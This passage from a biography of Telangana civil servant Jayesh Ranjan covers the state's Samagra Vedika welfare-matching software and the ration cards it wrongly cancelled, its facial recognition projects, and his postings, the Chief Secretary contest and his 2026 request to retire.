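By July 2022, 491,899 people had asked for a check. Officials had decided 205,734 of the cases and approved 15,471, or 7.5 per cent. The Pulitzer Center treats this as the minimum share of wrongful cancellations and contrasts it with the state's claim that fewer than 5 per cent of cases involved a car or house tagged to the wrong person, but the two figures measure different things. The state used 17 criteria for cancelling cards, according to Deccan Herald, and some cancellations came before Samagra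 Vedika, so the software did not cause every error. People with a good case were also more likely to apply, which would make 7.5 per cent too high for all cancelled cards, though some eligible families probably never applied. Still, the state took food support from more than 15,000 households that it later accepted were entitled to it. If officials approved all the applications at the same rate, that number would rise to about 37,000.

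In November 2023 the High Court found two women eligible, but they had to wait until the state issued new ration cards, according to The Reporters' Collective. South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards* (2024) reported that the new government then used Samagra Vedika to vet applications for those cards.

Ranjan responded on the state's behalf in Al Jazeera's investigation. He said that the old system of visits left too much to officials' discretion and led to corruption, and that Samagra Vedika was "transparent and accountable". He added that departments had checked samples in several places and found very high accuracy, and that the state had bought the software by open tender. He dismissed the criticisms as "misgivings".

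His point about corruption is serious, since officials and false claimants had long diverted welfare. The claim of transparency is much weaker. His own department refused to release the source code or even the data formats, saying Posidex had rights over them, and he did not supply the accuracy checks he cited. Amnesty spent a year trying to test Posidex's general matching product with made-up records, but gave up because access cost too much.

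On 19 October 2018, three weeks after the Supreme Court restricted the use of Aadhaar identity numbers, Ranjan emailed the head of the national IT ministry and offered Samagram as a way to get a "360-degree view" of people without using Aadhaar. The Reporters' Collective obtained the email and reported it in *Telangana Offered Its Own 360 Degree Citizen Tracking System To Modi Govt* (2020). In a July 2019 speech, Ranjan praised the system, saying that, given one name, he could produce a person's entire digital footprint with about 96 per cent accuracy. If the other 4 per cent of profiles were wrong, that would affect 1.2 million of the state's 30 million residents.

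Ranjan's colleague G. T. Venkateshwar Rao, the state's commissioner for electronic services, made the legal defence in 2020. He argued that the state did not need consent because it was only combining data it already held, and that the Supreme Court's 2017 privacy judgment allowed limits on privacy to protect revenue and welfare. Smitha Krishna Prasad, a privacy lawyer, replied that the judgment also requires a specific law and a proportionate method. Rao's claim that the system did not profile people in general is hard to accept, because a journalist from The Reporters' Collective watched an official type in a sports star's name and bring up 12 records and a family tree.

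Ranjan promoted Samagra Vedika and defended it after its errors became public, but no source reports that he set the matching threshold or ordered any card cancelled. The dispute continued after he left the department. In July 2026 two rights groups asked the government to stop using Samagra Vedika and to drop a planned "unified card" that would hold each resident's full welfare profile, according to South First's *Rights organisations want Telangana to drop ‘illegal’ unified card plan* (2026).

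### Facial recognition

Facial recognition software turns a photograph into a set of measurements and looks for a close match among stored images. Telangana had more facial recognition projects than any other Indian state, according to The News Minute's *Telangana has the largest number of facial recognition projects in India*. The best known were the police projects, which were outside Ranjan's department. Since 2018, officers have been able to photograph someone with a phone app and compare the picture with a national database of offenders and missing people.

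Police stopped Masood in the street in 2021, told him to take off his Covid mask and photographed him when he refused. He sued, arguing that the practice had no legal basis and lacked safeguards. As a Muslim who worked with minorities, he also feared a false match, he said in Context's *In India's surveillance hotspot, facial recognition taken to court*. In January 2022, the High Court asked the state to respond, according to JURIST's *India court directs government to reply to policing and facial recognition technology* (2022).

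The police commissioner, C. V. Anand, replied that officers used the tool only on suspects and missing people, that it could not track the public, and that it had adequate safeguards. MediaNama (2023) pointed out that his statement did not describe the safeguards or explain what makes someone a suspect. Anand had told reporters a few weeks earlier that his force did not use facial recognition because it would violate human rights.

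In January 2020, the state also tested a facial recognition app for checking voters' identities at ten polling stations in Kompally, near Hyderabad. The app's average accuracy was 78 per cent, which the state's technology agency blamed partly on bad lighting and poor networks (Internet Freedom Foundation's *Illegal use of Facial Recognition for Voter Verification in Telangana*). An error rate of about one in five would be far too high for deciding who may vote. The election commission said afterwards that it had made no decision about further use.

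Pensioners have to prove each year that they are alive, and the state's remote identity check saves them a trip to a government office. The software tests whether a selfie shows a living person, compares the name with its known variants, and then matches the face with a photograph on file. The agency reported 94 per cent accuracy for pensioners.

In September 2025, Telangana's chief electoral officer confirmed that the state had used data on 216,488 voters, including their photographs, for these checks between March 2019 and July 2021. The election authorities had given the state access to the data to print voter cards, and the officer said no one had told his office about the other use. The Reporters' Collective, which published his letter, calls the use illegal. It also found a Posidex invoice to the state for linking the pension check to election data. When the officer asked whether private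 companies had seen the voters' records, the state did not answer. Ranjan headed the IT department throughout this period, but The Reporters' Collective did not report whether he knew where the photographs came from.

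## Change of government, removal from IT and request to retire, 2023 to 2026

Ranjan was still running the IT department when the Congress party took over from the BRS in December 2023. The new Chief Minister, A. Revanth Reddy, soon began replacing senior officials. On 3 January 2024 his government transferred 26 IAS officers, according to South First's *Telangana govt IAS reshuffle* (2024). One was Smita Sabharwal, secretary to the previous Chief Minister, who moved to the state's finance commission. That June, after the national elections, the government also moved several department heads and the commissioner of Hyderabad's city corporation. Deccan Chronicle's *TG government undertakes major reshuffle of senior IAS officers* calls this the first major reshuffle of senior officers under Congress.

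Neither round moved Ranjan, although he was close to K. T. Rama Rao, by then one of the government's leading opponents. No official reason is on record, but the most likely explanation is his experience with investors. The new government had only weeks to prepare for the World Economic Forum's annual meeting, held in Davos each January. Suares notes that Ranjan had already been there with ministers.

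Ranjan's job was also less political than Sabharwal's. Her influence had come from working beside the Chief Minister, while his came largely from knowing companies that any government would want to attract. Congress trusted him enough to let him present its AI strategy in September 2024.

### The investment cell and SPEED

The government removed Ranjan from the IT department on 27 April 2025, in an order that moved 20 officers. He became chief executive of two units in the Chief Minister's Office, the Industry and Investment Cell and SPEED (Smart Proactive Efficient and Effective Delivery). The Congress government had created SPEED to get projects approved quickly and to turn announced investments into actual ones. E. V. Narasimha Reddy, until then the director of school education, became his deputy.

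The Chief Secretary, A. Santhi Kumari, was due to retire three days after the order, so the government had to fill her post and rearranged others at the same time. The order came on the day that the former Chief Minister, K. Chandrashekar Rao, attacked Revanth Reddy at a rally for the BRS's 25th anniversary, but the rally probably did not cause it.

Ranjan was already a Special Chief Secretary, so the new job did not raise his rank, though Suares calls it an elevation. It gave him a place in the Chief Minister's Office, from which he could press other departments to settle an investor's case. But he no longer ran a department with its own policies, staff and budget, and he lost the AI programme. He could still help a technology company get land or power, but another official was now responsible for drafting the rules for the state's use of AI.

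It is unclear whether he gave up one major department or two. The News Minute's *Jayesh Rajan moved out of IT, Smita Sabharwal transferred* says he headed both industries and IT until the transfer, whereas Telangana Today gives his old title as IT and sports.

He also received full additional charge of youth affairs, tourism and culture, and became director of archaeology, both roles that Sabharwal had held. Police had recently summoned her for sharing an AI-generated image about the felling of trees at Kancha Gachibowli in Hyderabad, over which the government was under attack. Ranjan knew the work from running tourism in undivided Andhra Pradesh, but he had little time to settle in. The Miss World contest was to open in Telangana on 7 May, ten days after the order.

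### His successors in the IT department

Sanjay Kumar, a 1995-batch officer who had been in charge of labour and factories, took over the IT department from Ranjan. A later News Minute article, *Telangana*, says K. Ramakrishna Rao replaced Ranjan in April 2025, which contradicts the outlet's own report at the time.

The evidence for Kumar is much stronger. Officials from the National Informatics Centre, the national government's computing agency, paid him a formal visit in May 2025, and NIC Telangana's *Courtesy call to Newly Appointed Special Chief Secretary* (2025) names him as the new head of IT and industries. He still held both departments when Government of Telangana's *IAS* (2026), the transfer order of 25 February 2026, moved him to rural development. Ramakrishna Rao became Chief Secretary in the same reshuffle that removed Ranjan, and the later article probably confused the two appointments.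 The article also expands "FAC", the usual abbreviation for full additional charge, as "Foreign Affairs Committee", which shows that it was not based on a close reading of the orders.

Ramakrishna Rao did take charge of IT, but ten months later. The February 2026 order gave the department to N. Sridhar, who was already responsible for mines and geology. Deccan Chronicle reported that a memo soon changed this and left IT and industries with Rao, as Chief Secretary, "until further orders". Sridhar can only have held the IT post briefly, if at all. When he moved to the Chief Minister's Office that June, Telangana Today's *Major IAS reshuffle in Telangana, changes made in CMO and departments* (2026) listed his previous post as mines and geology.

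| Official named to head IT | From | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Sanjay Kumar | 27 April 2025 | Main post, together with industries |
| N. Sridhar | 25 February 2026 | Main post, but the government soon changed the order |
| K. Ramakrishna Rao | Shortly after 25 February 2026 | Additional charge, as Chief Secretary |
| Sanjay Jaju | 30 June 2026 | Additional charge, as Chief Secretary |

Jaju was IT secretary in undivided Andhra Pradesh and helped design Mee Seva, its online portal for government services, so he knew the subject. But a Chief Secretary supervises every department, and the IT department has had no senior head of its own since early 2026. Much of the daily work probably fell to officials such as Bhavesh Mishra. The February order changed Mishra's title from Deputy Secretary to Special Secretary in the department, according to APAC News Network. The October 2026 transfers did not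 change the IT post, so Jaju appears to have kept it.

### Urban development around Hyderabad

Ranjan spent eight months in the Chief Minister's Office. On 25 December 2025 the government made him Special Chief Secretary for urban development in the Hyderabad Metropolitan Development Authority (HMDA) area, a post Ramakrishna Rao had been holding in addition to his own. Ranjan kept tourism, archaeology and sports. Sports had gone to Kumar in April but had since returned to Ranjan.

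The transfer ended his formal role in attracting investment. Telangana Today (2025) reported that the Chief Secretary kept the investment cell and SPEED, a unit the government had set up to make things move faster, as additional charges. Narasimha Reddy also left, and Mishra took on the deputy's job in addition to his work in the IT department.

The timing drew criticism because Davos was again only weeks away. A colleague who had worked with Ranjan on earlier Davos meetings told The News Minute that moving him then would "hurt the interests of the state". The colleague was unnamed and hardly neutral, but the concern was reasonable because investors would now have to deal with people they did not know. The government may have judged that the city needed him more, but it gave no explanation beyond the order.

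The new post was a large one. HMDA had absorbed HUDA, which Ranjan once ran, so he was again dealing with planning and land in the capital. By early 2026 he was also Special Officer for Greater Hyderabad, Cyberabad and Malkajgiri, the three city corporations the state had formed by dividing the old one.

When a city has no elected council, Indian states usually appoint a special officer to exercise the council's powers. On that basis, Ranjan could approve budgets and contracts for most of Hyderabad that would normally need councillors' votes. The post gave him more direct authority over daily services than he had ever held, though it had little to do with technology.

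### The contempt notice

The urban post also brought Ranjan before the Telangana High Court. The Telangana Outdoor Media Owners Association and three other petitioners accused the state government of disobeying the court by issuing a new outdoor advertising policy for 2026. According to Indian Masterminds' *Who Is Jayesh Ranjan?*, they said the court had earlier told officials to consider the industry's submissions and give it a fair hearing before settling the policy.

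Their main grievance was over hoardings on private buildings, a large part of their business. They wanted permission to put them up and said officials had not properly examined the request. They also claimed that hundreds of thousands of livelihoods depended on outdoor advertising, including those of people who print, install and maintain the hoardings.

Justice N. V. Shravan Kumar ordered Ranjan to appear on 9 April, in person or through a lawyer, and explain the government's position. Such a notice requires a response but is not a finding of guilt. To succeed, the association would have to show that officials had deliberately disobeyed the court. Showing that they had heard and rejected the association's arguments would not be enough.

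Ranjan's personal role in the case is unclear. Indian Masterminds does not date the court's earlier directions, which may have come before he took the urban post in late December. The article first describes him as still in charge of IT and later gives his urban post, which is the one that fits the case. It was written before the hearing, so it does not report the outcome.

### The choice of Chief Secretary

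The same article called Ranjan a top contender for Chief Secretary. Ramakrishna Rao was due to retire in August 2025, but the government extended his service twice, for a total of ten months. When the second extension ended, the contenders were three officers of the 1992 batch: Ranjan, Vikas Raj and Jaju. Revanth Reddy chose Jaju, who was working for the national government in Delhi and had to be released before he could return. Jaju took charge on 30 June 2026, according to The Siasat Daily's *Sanjay Jaju officially takes charge as new Chief Secretary* (2026).

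Unnamed officials gave Deccan Chronicle several reasons for the decision. One was that the Chief Minister wanted the same person in the post until after Telangana's assembly election, due in December 2028. Jaju can serve until February 2029, whereas Ranjan was due to retire in September 2027 and Raj in February 2028.

An extension could have solved this problem for Raj but not for Ranjan. Ten more months, as Ramakrishna Rao received, would have let Raj stay until the month of the election, but Ranjan would still have had to leave in the summer of 2028.

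The second reason was political. Jaju had been in Delhi since 2014 and had never worked for the BRS government, while Ranjan had served it throughout. Prokerala's *Sanjay Jaju appointed new Chief Secretary of Telangana*, an agency report, also mentions this as a point in Jaju's favour. The Congress government had nevertheless kept Ranjan in IT for more than a year and then brought him into the Chief Minister's own office. The Chief Minister may have applied a stricter test for the post of Chief Secretary, who sees the business of every department and helps to run the state through an election.

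Officials also mentioned Jaju's contacts in Delhi. Telangana wanted approval or money from the national government for projects including an extension of the Hyderabad metro, new airports, a regional ring road and the clean-up of the Musi river. Ranjan's best contacts were with companies, which could do little to get ministries to act faster.

All of these reasons come from officials speaking anonymously, so it is impossible to say how much each one counted. The retirement dates alone would have left Ranjan almost no chance of the top post, because Jaju was now due to stay 17 months beyond Ranjan's retirement.

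Jaju also received additional charge of industries, IT, the investment cell and SPEED, and so held nearly all the posts through which Ranjan had dealt with investors. A newer agency, Invest Telangana, got its own chief executive in the same week. Deccan Chronicle's *Telangana Major IAS Reshuffle* (2026) reports that the job went to B. Ajith Reddy, a special secretary to the Chief Minister.

### The request to retire

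News that Ranjan wanted to leave came out in late October 2026. The Telugu newspaper Andhrajyothy reported in *వీఆర్‌ఎస్‌కు ఓ ఐఏయస్‌ దరఖాస్తు!* (2026) that a senior officer had applied to the Department of Personnel and Training in Delhi for voluntary retirement and was waiting for approval. It did not name the officer, but said he was due to retire in September 2027 and had overseen a prestigious international event for the state in May 2025. Both details fit Ranjan, and the event was probably Miss World.

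Deccan Chronicle named him later the same day, 27 October. IANS reported that Ranjan then confirmed he had begun the process of seeking voluntary retirement nearly 11 months early, but he is not known to have confirmed anything else.

Ranjan's next job is a matter of speculation. Andhrajyothy wrote that he would take an important position at a well-known American company as soon as the approval came. Deccan Chronicle wrote that the offer was from a US-based international organisation, but that no one had officially confirmed it. Neither paper names the employer, and both reports may come from the same rumour. A move to a technology company would matter more than most other moves, because Ranjan spent a decade negotiating with such companies for the state.

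His reasons are unknown too. Losing the contest for Chief Secretary may have contributed, as may a good offer with less than a year of service left. Another Telangana officer, S. A. M. Rizvi, left for the private sector in October 2025 with eight years left to serve. Deccan Chronicle's *IAS Officer Rizvi Opts For VRS* (2025) mentions speculation that he left because of frequent transfers, as the government had moved him four times in two years. Ranjan's postings had also become short after his long stay in IT, but he has not publicly complained about them.

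On 28 October, the day after Ranjan's confirmation, the government transferred him again. He became Special Chief Secretary for environment, forests, science and technology, with additional charge of EPTRI, the state's environmental training and research institute. The science and technology portfolio does not include the IT department. He kept his rank but lost urban development, the three city corporations, sports and the heritage post. Tourism had already passed to A. Vani Prasad. Sarfaraz Ahmad, HMDA's commissioner, took over urban development and the corporations as additional charges, according to *Telangana govt transfers 12 IAS officers in key departments* (Reddy, 2026).

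*IAS Officers Including Jayesh Ranjan Transferred* (Srinivas, 2026) reported that the official explanation was "the exigency of administration". This phrase explains very little, since the February order also contains it. The timing suggests that the government did not want a departing official in charge of the capital, although the order also moved 11 others.

There is no known report that the authorities have accepted or refused his request. Rizvi received approval and a fixed departure date, but no such date has emerged for Ranjan. His last known posting is the environment department.
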